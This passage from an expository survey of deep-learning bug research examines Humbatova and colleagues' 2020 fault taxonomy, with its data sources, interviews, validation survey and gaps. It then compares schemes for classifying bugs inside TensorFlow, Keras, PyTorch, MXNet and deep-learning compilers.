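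The greatest change was that TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, runs operations immediately by default, as ordinary Python does, instead of first building a graph and then running it. The Fibonacci program would now run in the order its author expected. Optimisers now set up their own extra variables, so the crash with Adam no longer occurs in that form. A tensor of the wrong shape usually causes an error at the line that uses it, so the part of the definition that ties unaligned tensors to graph construction largely no longer applies, though the mistake is as easy to make as before.

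Confusion with the computation model still occurs, but only when developers have TensorFlow turn a function into a graph, which they do to make it faster. TensorFlow then traces the function, running its Python statements once to record the operations. When an "if" statement in the function tests a global Python variable, the graph keeps the branch chosen during tracing, even if the variable changes later. This is much the same mistake as the "if" that never switched parameters.

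## The 2020 taxonomy of faults built from code, questions and interviews

Zhang and colleagues listed seven root causes and Islam and colleagues listed ten, both using only what developers had posted or committed. Humbatova and colleagues built a new taxonomy without starting from a ready-made list, and they also interviewed developers. They released it as a technical report in August 2019 and published it in 2020 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) takes its list of possible fault types from this taxonomy. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski name it among the studies of real faults that DeepCrime is based on. DeepCrime is a tool that inserts artificial bugs before a model is trained.

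Humbatova and colleagues say a deep-learning fault occurs when the deep-learning component behaves inadequately for its task and the root cause is a human mistake during development or training. They take the idea of inadequate, or "functionally insufficient", behaviour from a safety standard for road vehicles.

### From 564 projects to 149 faults

The researchers found projects by searching GitHub for Python files that mentioned TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. They dropped projects with fewer than five contributors, no open issues, fewer than 100 commits or very few followers. One researcher removed tutorials and collections of code examples by hand. This left 564 projects: 121 for TensorFlow, 175 for Keras and 268 for PyTorch.

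The bugs come from at most 300 of the 564 projects, because the researchers kept only the 100 projects for each framework with the most bug reports and proposed code changes. These projects had 8,577 reports and proposals and 28,423 commits that looked like fixes. Filtering for deep-learning vocabulary left 1,392 reports and proposals and 1,981 commits.

For each framework, the researchers took up to 1,000 of the most viewed Stack Overflow questions that had an accepted answer, 2,653 in all. This favours common problems that somebody could solve, and probably older ones, since views accumulate.

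They labelled 1,059 artefacts from this pool: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 271 GitHub reports and proposals, and 311 commits. Only 149 of them, or 14%, described a fault that was specific to deep learning and had an identifiable cause. The others received one of three labels. "False positive" meant that the artefact did not concern a fix, or that the bug was in the framework itself. "Generic" meant an ordinary programming error, such as a loop with the wrong stopping condition. "Unclear" meant a problem specific to deep learning whose root cause they could not trace.

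Humbatova and colleagues do not break down the 910 rejected artefacts by label, so readers can't tell how many were generic bugs, and therefore how much of the trouble in these projects the taxonomy leaves out. The artefacts labelled "unclear" presumably include some of the hardest bugs to diagnose, which a taxonomy of known causes can't represent.

### Twenty interviews

The researchers suspected that GitHub and Stack Overflow mostly contained code-level problems rather than mistakes in designing and training models, so they interviewed ten researchers and ten practitioners. Twelve were personal contacts, four were among the most active answerers on Stack Overflow, and four were freelancers from Upwork. The interviewees' experience with deep learning ranged from three months to nine years, with a median of three years.

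Interviews lasted 37 minutes on average. Two team members ran each interview, because earlier research had found that many people talk more to two interviewers than to one. They first asked a general question about the problems and bugs the developer had faced, then asked about broad topics such as training data, model structure, hyperparameters, the loss function and hardware.

Two evaluators tagged each transcript. They rarely disagreed about what kind of fault a developer was describing, but they often differed on whether there was anything to tag. They gave conflicting tags to only 6 of 297 passages. In 196 cases, about two-thirds of the total, only one evaluator had tagged the passage. A moderator kept 146 of these and discarded 50.

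The team removed 19 interview tags as too general. The remaining 226 tags and the 149 artefacts make up the taxonomy's 375 instances. The two units are not really comparable, because an artefact is usually one problem that somebody fixed or asked about, while an interview tag is something a developer remembered, which may have lasted an afternoon or recurred for years.

### The five categories

The finished tree has 24 inner categories, counting the five at the top, and 92 leaf categories:

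| Top category | Subcategory | Code and questions | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model type and properties | 6 | 20 |
| | Layers | 23 | 25 |
| Tensors and Inputs | Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| | Wrong input | 32 | 15 |
| Training | Hyperparameters | 10 | 26 |
| | Loss function | 7 | 16 |
| | Validation and testing | 2 | 4 |
| | Preprocessing of training data | 13 | 37 |
| | Optimiser | 3 | 3 |
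| | Training data quality | 2 | 60 |
| | Training process | 0 | 14 |
| GPU Usage | none | 10 | 1 |
| API | none | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 149 | 226 |

**Model** covers the structure of the network. Faults under "model type and properties" affect the whole network. One interviewee's team assumed that the two halves of their model, the encoder and the decoder, needed at least four layers each, but got better results with half as many. Layer faults are local and fall into three groups. The first covers layers that are missing, redundant or of the wrong type; an interviewee described colleagues who used kinds of layer unsuited to their input. The second covers a layer's settings, such as so many neurons that training became very slow. The third covers the activation function, which transforms a unit's sum before the unit passes it on. A developer working on speech recognition improved a model by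 replacing S-shaped activation functions with linear ones.

**Tensors and Inputs** covers data of the wrong shape, type or format. A wrong tensor shape arises inside the program's calculations, for instance when a developer uses a transposed tensor, with rows and columns swapped. A wrong input is one that a layer or function can't properly use, such as text where it needs numbers. These mistakes are usually easy to notice, but one interviewee loaded data with the channels (the colours, in an image) on the first axis instead of the last, and never understood how the program still ran.

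**Training** is the largest category. Its subcategories range from single settings to the data themselves:

| Subcategory | Example |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Changing the learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 moved accuracy by up to 10% to 15% |
| Loss function | The loss let a model predict one class very well and fail on the others |
| Validation and testing | The developer split the data wrongly into training and test sets |
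| Preprocessing of training data | The program never normalised its input, that is, brought the values to a common scale |
| Optimiser | The developer set epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, too low |
| Training data quality | Some training examples had the wrong label |
| Training process | The program tried to restore a model from a saved file that did not exist |

**GPU Usage** covers faults in using graphics processors, which do most of the computing in deep learning. In one fault, the program referred to the wrong device. **API** covers calls that break the framework's rules. Three of its 20 cases are missing initialisations of global variables, much like the Adam crash in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

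The researchers also calculated what share of the faults from GitHub and Stack Overflow had led to a crash or error message. It was 76% for wrong tensor shapes, between 80% and 100% for the three kinds of wrong input, 85% for layer properties and 80% for API faults. They left out faults from the interviews because the developers often had not said what happened.

The lower levels of the tree are much less reliable than the upper ones. At least 43 of the 92 leaves contain a single case, including nine of the ten under GPU Usage. Some leaves also overlap. "Missing softmax layer" and "missing softmax activation function" are in different groups, although Keras lets developers add softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) either way. A layer with a wrongly defined input shape belongs under Model, while data of the wrong shape for a layer belong under Tensors and Inputs. If the layer expects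 ten columns and the data have five, the correct category depends on which number the developer intended. Beizer's scheme had the same problem with a mistyped variable name.

The data categories also don't entirely fit the definition of a fault. "Not enough training data" is one of the most frequent tags in the interviews, and the researchers cite medical privacy as one reason data is hard to collect. A hospital team that isn't allowed to use more patient records has a serious problem, but it hasn't obviously made a mistake. The interviews widened the taxonomy beyond faults, towards difficulties in general.

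### Where the 0 log 0 bug belongs

The 0 log 0 bug belongs most naturally under Training, in the loss function subcategory. Humbatova and colleagues don't discuss this bug, so the placement is an inference from their definitions. They define "wrong loss function calculation", a leaf with nine cases, as an error in a custom loss function that leads to poor or faulty behaviour. The handwritten cross-entropy fits that description.

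A neighbouring leaf with one case, "missing masking of invalid values to zero", fits almost as well. *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022) uses nearly the same name for the 0 log 0 mistake, but its recommended fix keeps the probability from falling below 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the leaf's name suggests replacing invalid values with zero. Two careful readers could choose different leaves. Both leaves are under the loss function, which is where the developer has to look, so the middle level of the tree is more useful here than the lowest.

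### What the interviews added

The five most frequent tags from GitHub and Stack Overflow and the five most frequent from the interviews have only one in common, missing preprocessing:

| Tag | Code and questions | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor with the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Layer receives data of the wrong shape | 16 | 2 |
| Preprocessing step left out | 11 | 22 |
| API used wrongly | 10 | 0 |
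| Method receives data of the wrong shape | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Suboptimal network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong labels for training data | 1 | 12 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |

Training has 53% of the cases, but without the interviews it would have 25%, and Tensors and Inputs would be the largest category, with 36%. The 53% depends on how many people the researchers happened to interview. With half as many interview tags in the same proportions, it would have been about 45%. The counts are therefore useful for comparing the two sources, but the combined percentages don't estimate how common each kind of fault is.

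The difference between the sources makes sense because a Stack Overflow answer can't supply missing training data, and the sample included only questions with an accepted answer. The interviewers may also have influenced the results by asking about training data, model structure, hyperparameters and the loss function, the areas where the interviews contributed most. Humbatova and colleagues don't list APIs among the interview topics, and no interview tag fell under API. But the interviewers also asked about hardware and obtained only one GPU fault, so their prompts can't fully explain the difference.

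All four interviewees recruited through Stack Overflow thought that its questions did not fully represent the problems of real deep-learning projects, and one spoke of "two worlds, completely different worlds". One reason they gave was that engineers in industry have more experience in writing and tracing code, while people on Stack Overflow ask how to stack layers into a valid model or why training diverges. Another was that many questions come from beginners who have not understood the documentation, or who are new to linear algebra and neural networks.

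These are the opinions of four people who had read a great many questions, but they don't quite match the counts. Questions about stacking layers or diverging training would fall under Model or Training, yet shape errors are the most common fault in the artefacts. Part of the reason may be the title filter, which removed every Stack Overflow question with the word "how" in its title. A question titled "How should I stack these layers?" would never have reached the labellers. The published counts also combine Stack Overflow and GitHub, so they don't show what each site contributed.

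### The survey of 21 developers

To check the finished taxonomy, Humbatova and colleagues surveyed ten researchers and eleven practitioners they had not interviewed. They divided the tree into 15 categories, described each with examples, and asked respondents whether they had ever encountered such a problem. Those who answered yes also rated its severity and the effort needed to identify and fix it. The last column of the table gives the number of raters, inferred from the published percentages.

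| Category | Had encountered it | Called it critical | Reported high effort | Implied raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 61% | 78% | 18 |
| Hyperparameters | 86% | 11% | 44% | 18 |
| Preprocessing of training data | 86% | 28% | 33% | 18 |
| Model type and properties | 81% | 13% | 19% | 16 |
| Layer properties | 76% | 13% | 6% | 16 |
| Training process | 68% | 46% | 54% | 13 |
| Wrong tensor shape | 67% | 21% | 0% | 14 |
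| API | 67% | 29% | 21% | 14 |
| Loss function | 65% | 31% | 31% | 13 |
| Wrong input | 62% | 8% | 0% | 13 |
| Validation and testing | 60% | 25% | 33% | 12 |
| Optimiser | 57% | 0% | 8% | 12 |
| GPU usage | 52% | 27% | 27% | 11 |
| Activation function | 43% | 0% | 11% | 9 |
| Missing, redundant or wrong layer | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5 |

Of the 15 categories, 13 were each known to at least half of the respondents, and the average respondent knew 9.7. Wrong shapes and wrong inputs make up more than a third of the faults from GitHub and Stack Overflow, but none of the respondents who rated them reported high effort, and about 70% reported low effort. Training data quality accounts for only 2 of the 149 artefacts, yet respondents rated problems with training data as critical more often than any others. Ranking faults by how often they appear online therefore gives a lot of weight to ones that take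 little effort to fix.

With only 21 respondents, the individual figures are rough. For GPU usage, 52% means 11 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 72%. Only five of the 13 categories have an interval entirely above 50%: training data, hyperparameters, preprocessing, model type and layer properties. The severity ratings are even rougher, since the 27% who called GPU faults critical were three people. The intervals also assume a random sample, but 13 of the respondents were personal contacts of the researchers. The large differences, such as the one between training data and tensor shapes, are probably still real, but the order of the categories in the middle of the table is not reliable.

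A larger survey of the same kind would have narrowed the intervals but tested little else. In *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*, Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022) propose evaluating a taxonomy in three steps. The first examines its structure, which means checking whether the classes cover the cases, have the right level of detail and do not overlap. The second examines its applicability, above all whether different users classify the same cases alike. The third examines its purpose, which includes the relevance of the classes and what they add to earlier taxonomies.

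The survey by Humbatova and colleagues is mainly evidence that the taxonomy's categories are relevant to developers. A developer who has had trouble with training data will answer yes to that category even if the specific fault types under it are poorly defined. Broad categories also get more yes answers than narrow ones, which may be why the narrow category for missing or wrong layers came last. Respondents were not asked to classify bugs, so the survey does not measure whether different people would classify the same bug in the same way.

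The survey also asked for faults that the taxonomy lacked, and respondents offered seven. Three were generic coding problems, and one described an effect instead of a cause. The researchers say the other three already had a place in the tree, under "missing API call", "wrong management of memory resources" and "wrong selection of features". They suggest that respondents overlooked them because the survey gave too few examples. That may be right, but it would still mean that some developers couldn't find their own faults in the taxonomy from its descriptions.

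The survey also could not establish that the list was complete, because it relied on the memories of 21 people. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) reports seven categories of fault that existing taxonomies did not cover, all in attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text to one another. Still, the survey was a serious effort by the standards of the field. Kaplan and colleagues cite a review in which about a third of software engineering taxonomies had no validation, and nearly half had only an illustration of their use.

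### Causes only, and the comparison with Zhang and colleagues

Humbatova and colleagues classify a fault by its root cause and ignore its effects. They compared their tree with the seven causes of Zhang and colleagues as follows:

| Cause in Zhang and colleagues | Counterpart in the 2020 taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Incorrect model parameter or structure | Suboptimal network structure (Model) and suboptimal hyperparameters tuning (Training) |
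| Structure inefficiency | The same two leaves |
| Unaligned tensor | Wrong tensor shape, and part of wrong shape of input data |
| API misuse | Wrong API usage |
| Confusion with the computation model | None |
| API change | None, counted as generic |
| Others | Preprocessing of training data; generic errors left out |

The decision to ignore effects removes the awkward boundary between a wrong structure and an inefficient one. An oversized network now has one place in the tree, whether the developer notices slow training or poor accuracy. The taxonomy still depends partly on effects, because "suboptimal" is a judgement about results. A number of training rounds is suboptimal only if another number would have worked better, and a developer usually learns that by trying. A more practical problem is that a developer who knows only the symptom cannot look it up in the tree. Someone whose model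 is stuck at 57% accuracy would have to consider most of the faults under Model and Training.

The mapping also works better for categories than for individual bugs. Zhang and colleagues discuss the 0 log 0 bug under "incorrect model parameter or structure", but neither of the two leaves matched to that category describes it. The network's structure was adequate, and no hyperparameter was at fault, although a higher learning rate made the crash happen sooner. Converting the older counts with this table would put the bug in the wrong branch.

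From the comparison, Humbatova and colleagues conclude that 79 of their 92 leaves are new. That count is too high. The older definition of an incorrect parameter or structure mentions the learning rate and missing layers, yet they count the tree's leaf for the learning rate and its six leaves for particular missing layers as new. Many of the "new" leaves subdivide an old category rather than identify a kind of mistake that nobody had noticed. The clearest additions are in training data quality, which the earlier list did not include as a cause. These additions came almost entirely from the interviews. The researchers also compared the tree with mutation operators, the rules for inserting artificial bugs, and found counterparts for only six leaves.

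### What the taxonomy leaves out

Most of the gaps are deliberate. Humbatova and colleagues wanted to classify the faults people make when they build deep-learning systems with a framework, so they excluded bugs inside the frameworks. They also excluded generic programming errors, which made up almost all of the 100 GitHub items they sampled before filtering.

They also excluded API changes as generic, because any program that uses other people's libraries can break when those libraries change. But API changes were the largest category in Zhang and colleagues' data. The exclusion is also not quite consistent, since the API category includes a leaf called "deprecated API", for the use of a function that the framework's developers are phasing out.

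The taxonomy omits confusion with the computation model because the researchers regarded it as a beginner's difficulty and had removed examples, toy programs and tutorials. They also say that Zhang and colleagues never observed it on GitHub, but Zhang and colleagues counted three such bugs there. That is too few to call it common in maintained projects, but it shows that the confusion was not limited to people asking for advice.

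The interviewees also raised problems outside these limits. One of their main concerns was that versions of different libraries and frameworks were incompatible. They were also dissatisfied with the documentation, which one developer found even worse outside computer vision. Many complained that the frameworks gave limited support for custom layers, custom loss functions and saving models. The interviewees also lacked tools for evaluating performance and for converting models from one framework to another.

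Humbatova and colleagues discuss these complaints under the heading of common problems but give them no branch in the taxonomy. Some fall outside the definition of a fault, because a missing conversion tool is not a mistake by the person who needs it. Version conflicts are harder to exclude, because a developer who installs two incompatible libraries has made a mistake, and the system may not run at all. The title filter had already removed installation questions from the Stack Overflow sample, so such problems were most likely to come up in the interviews, as they did.

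## Separate schemes for bugs inside frameworks and compilers, from 2020

The 2020 taxonomy excludes bugs inside the frameworks, but users often can't tell whether a bug is in their own code or in the framework. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a Keras user who trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, immediately reloaded it and measured 50% accuracy. The user's code was correct, but Keras had altered the model's weights. Keras gave no error message, and in a larger program most people would have searched their own code first.

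A bug inside a framework can affect every program that uses the faulty function, whereas a badly chosen learning rate harms only the project that uses it. Tambon and colleagues counted more than 111,000 GitHub repositories that used TensorFlow.

Frameworks also need different categories because their developers do different work. They write the code behind the functions that users call, in C++ as well as Python, and adapt it to many kinds of processor. They can cause a deadlock between threads or a memory leak in code that users never see. But a framework has no training data of its own, so mislabelled or missing examples can't be bugs in it.

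### Eleven causes inside TensorFlow

Jia and colleagues published a first version of their TensorFlow study in 2020 and extended it in 2021. They collected 202 bug fixes from pull requests submitted between December 2017 and March 2019. In a pull request, a contributor proposes a code change and core developers review it. Two graduate students labelled the bugs separately and initially agreed on 92.57% of them. The team started from taxonomies of ordinary software bugs and added a category only when no existing one could be adapted.

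| Root cause | Share | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 22.3% | Wrong assignment, initialisation or format of variables | A layer could not pass on its name because a parameter was missing |
| Inconsistency | 16.8% | Parts no longer fit together after an API change or update | One change removed an operation while another added a call to it |
| Corner case | 15.3% | Wrong handling of an unusual input | A pooling operation received an empty batch |
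| Type confusion | 12.4% | Mismatched data types | A default zero and a sequence length had different number types |
| Logic error | 9.9% | Wrong program flow or order of steps | Two layers shared a variable, but only one received its compressed version |
| Configuration error | 7.4% | Wrong configuration | A build failed because a library path was not set |
| Referenced types error | 5.0% | Missing or unnecessary include or import statement | A C++ file lacked a header |
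| Dimension mismatch | 4.0% | Tensor dimensions that do not match | An output tensor was too large by one |
| Algorithm | 3.0% | Wrong logic in an algorithm | A loss function returned 0.333 instead of 0.5 |
| Memory | 3.0% | Incorrect use of memory | An exception could cause a memory leak |
| Concurrency | 1.0% | Faulty synchronisation | Several threads were waiting, but the program woke only one |

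In the algorithm example, the faulty loss function is built into TensorFlow, not handwritten by a user. The function compares the difference between each pair of labels with the difference between the corresponding predictions. For the labels 0, 0.5 and 1 and three equal predictions, the squared errors are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which average 0.5. TensorFlow divided by the wrong numbers when it computed this average. A user who followed the usual advice and replaced a handwritten loss with this built-in one would have introduced the bug.

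The definitions of "algorithm" and "logic error" make the two categories hard to tell apart, since both cover wrong logic and much of TensorFlow consists of algorithms. The low share of bugs classified as "algorithm" therefore doesn't show that TensorFlow's mathematics was nearly free of bugs.

Jia and colleagues also recorded six symptoms: functional errors (36%), crashes (27%), build failures (24%), warnings and similar defects in code quality (11%), and hangs and slowness (1.5% each). To relate symptoms to causes they used lift, which is how often a cause and a symptom occur together divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. By this measure, build failures were associated with inconsistencies, configuration errors and missing includes. But they counted any lift above 1 as a correlation, and some categories had only 10 or 15 bugs, so a value slightly above 1 could easily be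 due to chance.

### A thousand bugs in four frameworks

*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger sample, with 250 bugs each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Deeplearning4j (DL4J), a framework written mainly in Java and C++. The bugs were fixed between June 2018 and October 2021. Two authors labelled them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.35 on the first 5% of the bugs and above 0.95 after training and discussion.

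They divided a framework into five levels. The top level, the user-level API, which users call directly, had 193 bugs. Below it, the code that builds, transforms and runs the computation graph had 175, and the individual operations, such as convolution, had 260. General utilities had 158, and the lowest level, which deals with particular hardware and operating systems, had 59. The remaining 155 bugs were in configuration files, which belong to none of the levels.

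The table below shows how the 13 root causes combine with the three main symptoms. Its rows leave out bugs that made the framework slow, made it hang or had no recorded symptom.

| Root cause | Total | Crash | Wrong behaviour without a crash | Build failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm implementation | 152 | 94 | 40 | 3 |
| Type issue | 142 | 95 | 32 | 4 |
| Misconfiguration | 134 | 8 | 3 | 123 |
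| Tensor shape misalignment | 122 | 80 | 39 | 1 |
| API misuse | 118 | 60 | 36 | 7 |
| Environment incompatibility | 86 | 49 | 8 | 25 |
| Incorrect exception handling | 55 | 32 | 23 | 0 |
| Incorrect assignment | 53 | 27 | 22 | 3 |
| Numerical issue | 34 | 11 | 21 | 1 |
| API incompatibility | 29 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Concurrency issue | 26 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong imported module | 16 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
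| Others | 33 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 514 | 243 | 188 |

Misconfiguration caused 65% of the build failures and environment incompatibility another 13%, so Chen and colleagues advise developers to check these causes first when a build fails. The advice is sound, but the split between the two causes is doubtful, and the combined figure of 79% is more reliable. For example, one MXNet build worked on Linux but failed on macOS because the two systems use different names for the library path. This bug fits the definition of environment incompatibility, which is neglect of an operating system's characteristics, but the fix was in a configuration file, and Chen and colleagues counted the bug as misconfiguration.

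Shape mistakes are also harder to notice inside a framework. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 of 24 shape mistakes in TensorFlow programs ended in an error. Inside the frameworks, 39 of 122 produced wrong behaviour without a crash. One PyTorch convolution, for example, padded the wrong dimensions and continued with the wrong values. Such mistakes probably go unnoticed because the framework normally checks shapes for the user, and nothing below it repeats the check.

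### Bugs that recur and bugs that come and go

*Fault Triggers in the TensorFlow Framework* (Du, Xiao and Sui, 2020) classifies bugs by what triggers them. A Bohrbug appears every time a well-defined set of conditions is met. A Mandelbug has complex conditions. It may depend on timing, the order of operations or the surrounding system, or it may take effect long after the faulty step. Some Mandelbugs, called aging-related, make failures more frequent or performance worse as the program runs, typically because of a memory leak. The 0 log 0 bug belongs to a user's program rather than to the framework, but it would be a Mandelbug under these definitions because it takes thousands of steps to cause a crash.

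They read 2,285 closed TensorFlow reports labelled as bugs. Only 953 (42%) described an actual bug. 45% did not, mostly because they requested new features, and 13% had too little information. Of the 953 bugs, 745 (78%) were Bohrbugs, 157 (16%) were Mandelbugs, and the rest were unclear. Reports of Mandelbugs stayed open for a median of 69 days, compared with 34 for Bohrbugs. *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Du, Sui and colleagues, 2022) extended the sample to 3,555 reports by adding MXNet and PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework. More than two-thirds of the bugs in each framework were Bohrbugs.

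Earlier studies had found smaller shares of Bohrbugs in the Linux kernel (56%) and the database MySQL (57%). Some of the difference may come from reporting, since users are less likely to report a failure that they can't repeat. The boundary between Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs is also uncertain. One bug given as an example of a Mandelbug occurs only on a Mac, which is a well-defined condition, so it could be counted as a Bohrbug. Counting all 22 environment-dependent bugs in the TensorFlow sample as Bohrbugs would raise the share of Bohrbugs only from 78% to 80%, so the main result does not depend on how they are classified.

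The scheme helps testers decide whether to run a test once or many times. It is less useful to developers trying to find the fault, because 737 of the 745 Bohrbugs have the same root cause, "semantic". This category covers any departure from the requirements or the programmer's intention that fits no narrower category.

### Silent bugs in Keras

Tambon and colleagues started from 1,168 closed reports about Keras and kept 77 reproducible bugs that did not stop the program. They sorted these by effect on the user's program into seven "impact scenarios": wrong calculation (23 bugs), wrong parameter setting (16), wrong displayed message (15), wrong saving or reloading (10), wrong resulting shape (6), performance degradation (4) and wrong structure (3).

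Each bug also received a level of impact from 1 to 4:

- At level 1 the bug affects only the display. One made Keras print hundreds of thousands of equals signs as a progress bar.
- At level 2 the user receives wrong information about a model that works. Keras averaged the losses of a batch of two examples and a batch of one as if they were the same size, and reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. The training itself used the right values.
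- At level 3 the bug changes how the model operates, usually with little effect on its output. A user set the learning rate to 0 during training, but the optimiser kept changing the weights.
- At level 4 the results change completely, as when the reloaded model lost half its accuracy.

This meaning of "silent" is broad enough to include the progress bar bug, which is obvious to users but did not stop the program. So not all of the 77 bugs produce wrong results.

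In a survey of 103 TensorFlow users, 73% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that cause errors or hangs. The researchers recruited them by emailing 4,187 people and posting on two Reddit forums, so the respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most users.

Only 29 of the bugs had a fix precise enough to identify the root cause using the 11 categories of Jia and colleagues. Processing caused 48% of these, compared with 22% in the earlier study. None came from corner cases or inconsistencies, which had caused 15% and 17% in the earlier study, and chance alone is unlikely to explain their absence. Tambon and colleagues suggest that corner cases usually cause a visible failure, but later work on compilers found many that do not.

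### Compilers

A deep-learning compiler converts a model into an intermediate representation, optimises it in that form, and then generates machine code for the chip. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Compiler Bugs* (2021), Shen and colleagues classified 603 bugs in three compilers, Apache's TVM, Facebook's Glow and Intel's nGraph, by root cause, symptom and compilation stage. Nearly 20% involved data types, especially those of tensors. The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) reports that, in studies of these compilers, bugs most often caused crashes and wrong code, and the stages that transform the intermediate representation had the most bugs.

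Researchers still use these categories. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) applied them to 42 newly confirmed bugs and placed 26 (62%) under "incorrect code logic", a category so broad that it gives testers little idea of what to try next.

Shen and colleagues studied compilers that receive a finished graph. PyTorch's torch.compile captures the graph itself, and this step can introduce other kinds of bugs. Its front end, TorchDynamo, steps through the program's instructions with placeholders instead of actual values and records the tensor operations. It also writes guards, which check that earlier assumptions, such as those about a tensor's shape, still hold before PyTorch reuses a compiled graph.

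Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, classified 123 TorchDynamo bugs into seven root causes with 15 subcategories. Language models summarised and grouped the bug reports, and two authors reviewed the results. TorchDynamo's step-by-step simulation caused 57 of the bugs, most often when handling user-defined classes. In one case, a program defined its own rule for when two objects are equal, but the compiled version used Python's default. The researchers then used GPT-5 to write tests for each root cause and found 23 new bugs, 15 of which developers confirmed.

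Li and colleagues studied only silent errors, but across all of torch.compile. Of their 116 bugs, 44 arose in translating operations into low-level code, 39 in managing memory and 23 in capturing or reusing the graph, while ten fell outside these types. The largest subcategory, with 25 bugs, concerns in-place operations, which overwrite a tensor instead of creating a new one. If two variables refer to the same memory, a change to one must also appear in the other, and the compiler sometimes failed to preserve this.

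One of the graph bugs closely resembles a mistake that Zhang and colleagues found in users' code. A model increased a counter at each call and returned the next entry of a list. The correct outputs were 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because a guard failed to detect the change in the counter and PyTorch reused an old graph. The developer of the TensorFlow program whose "if" never switched parameters had misunderstood how the framework worked, whereas the developer here was right to expect ordinary Python behaviour. The same symptom can therefore be a user's bug or a framework bug, depending on what the framework should do.

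Corner cases also appear among these silent errors. In 7 of the 23 bugs in generating low-level code, the compiler mishandled boundary cases such as infinite values. The Keras sample contains no corner-case bugs, probably mainly because it is small and limited to Keras.

Li and colleagues found that 41% of high-priority reports about torch.compile concerned wrong outputs, compared with 26% in the data of Shen and colleagues. Li and colleagues conclude that such errors are a particular problem in PyTorch's compiler. But Yuan and colleagues, who did not select bugs by priority, found that 28 of 123 front-end bugs, or 23%, produced inconsistent results. The 41% figure may be higher because developers give silent errors a higher priority.

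### Seven types from high-priority reports

The broadest of the framework schemes comes from Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*. They wanted to know whether automatic testing tools find the defects that developers care about. Six volunteers labelled 3,000 reports, 1,000 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch and Huawei's MindSpore, with a kappa of 0.804. After removing false positives, they arrived at seven types with 21 subtypes:

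| Type | Subtypes | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 5 | 25.7% | Training stops; a model cannot be exported |
| Functional | 2 | 17.4% | Faulty or missing functions |
| Performance | 3 | 16.0% | Slow execution; abnormal loss |
| Resource scheduling | 3 | 15.6% | Memory or GPU errors; an idle processor |
| Installation and deployment | 4 | 11.7% | Failed installation; conflicts with other tools |
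| Accuracy | 2 | 10.0% | Outputs that differ between devices |
| Wrong description | 2 | 3.6% | Misleading documentation; a missing tutorial |

Documentation is the clearest addition. Jia and colleagues had removed documentation fixes as superficial, and Du and colleagues had classed documentation and compile-time problems as non-bugs. The earlier work already included installation problems as build failures, and dependency bugs can start in any layer of the stack. Resource scheduling combines problems that other schemes divide among memory, concurrency and performance. Its subtype for memory and GPU errors is the largest single group Mu and colleagues report, at 13%.

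The 2025 scheme sorts bugs by symptom because reports rarely explain the root cause. The types still overlap, since a memory error can also stop training. The reports' "high priority" status is also uncertain. For TensorFlow, the researchers used the ordinary bug label, after checking 1,500 reports and judging over 90% to be high priority. Du and colleagues had found that only 42% of older reports with that label described actual bugs. Definitions explain part of the gap, because the 2025 scheme counts missing functions and tutorials as defects. The percentages therefore describe what people ask framework developers to fix, which includes more than faulty code.

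Existing testing tools that alter models and compare the results across frameworks had found defects in only eight of the scheme's 21 subtypes, and they were weakest at finding performance problems during training.

### How ordinary are framework bugs?

Jia and colleagues claim that TensorFlow's bugs resemble those of ordinary software. As support, they compare their figures with those of Tan and colleagues, who attributed about 80% of the bugs in Mozilla, Apache and the Linux kernel to semantic causes. Jia and colleagues give 85% for TensorFlow. They say this figure covers memory, configuration and include errors, but those three add up to only 15%, so the 85% must be all the other bugs. A category that covers most bugs in a browser and an operating system will cover most bugs in almost any program. Functional errors made up 36% of symptoms in TensorFlow and 50% to 70% in the other projects,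 so the symptoms match less well than the argument suggests.

The repairs are better evidence, because they mostly used the same kinds of code change as repairs to other software. Chen and colleagues' data also support this conclusion, although they emphasise the opposite. They say that causes involving the characteristics of deep-learning frameworks account for 50.2% of bugs. That figure includes every bug in four categories that are at least partly specific to deep learning. Counting only the 121 bugs in deep-learning algorithms, the 100 in tensor types and the 122 in tensor shapes gives 34%. Adding all 86 environment incompatibilities, which also occur in other software that runs on varied hardware, gives 43%. On either count, more than half of the bugs have ordinary causes.

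The argument for treating these bugs as unusual rests on the numerical and silent ones. Only 34 of the bugs in the four frameworks (3.4%) are numerical, but 21 of those gave wrong behaviour without a crash. Some numerical bugs are still simple coding mistakes. In MXNet, a negative index should count back from the end of an array, so −2 in an array of ten means position 8, but the code subtracted instead of adding and got 12. *An Empirical Study on Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning Programs* collected 400 numerical bugs from programs built on TensorFlow and PyTorch, so it can't show how common they are inside the frameworks.

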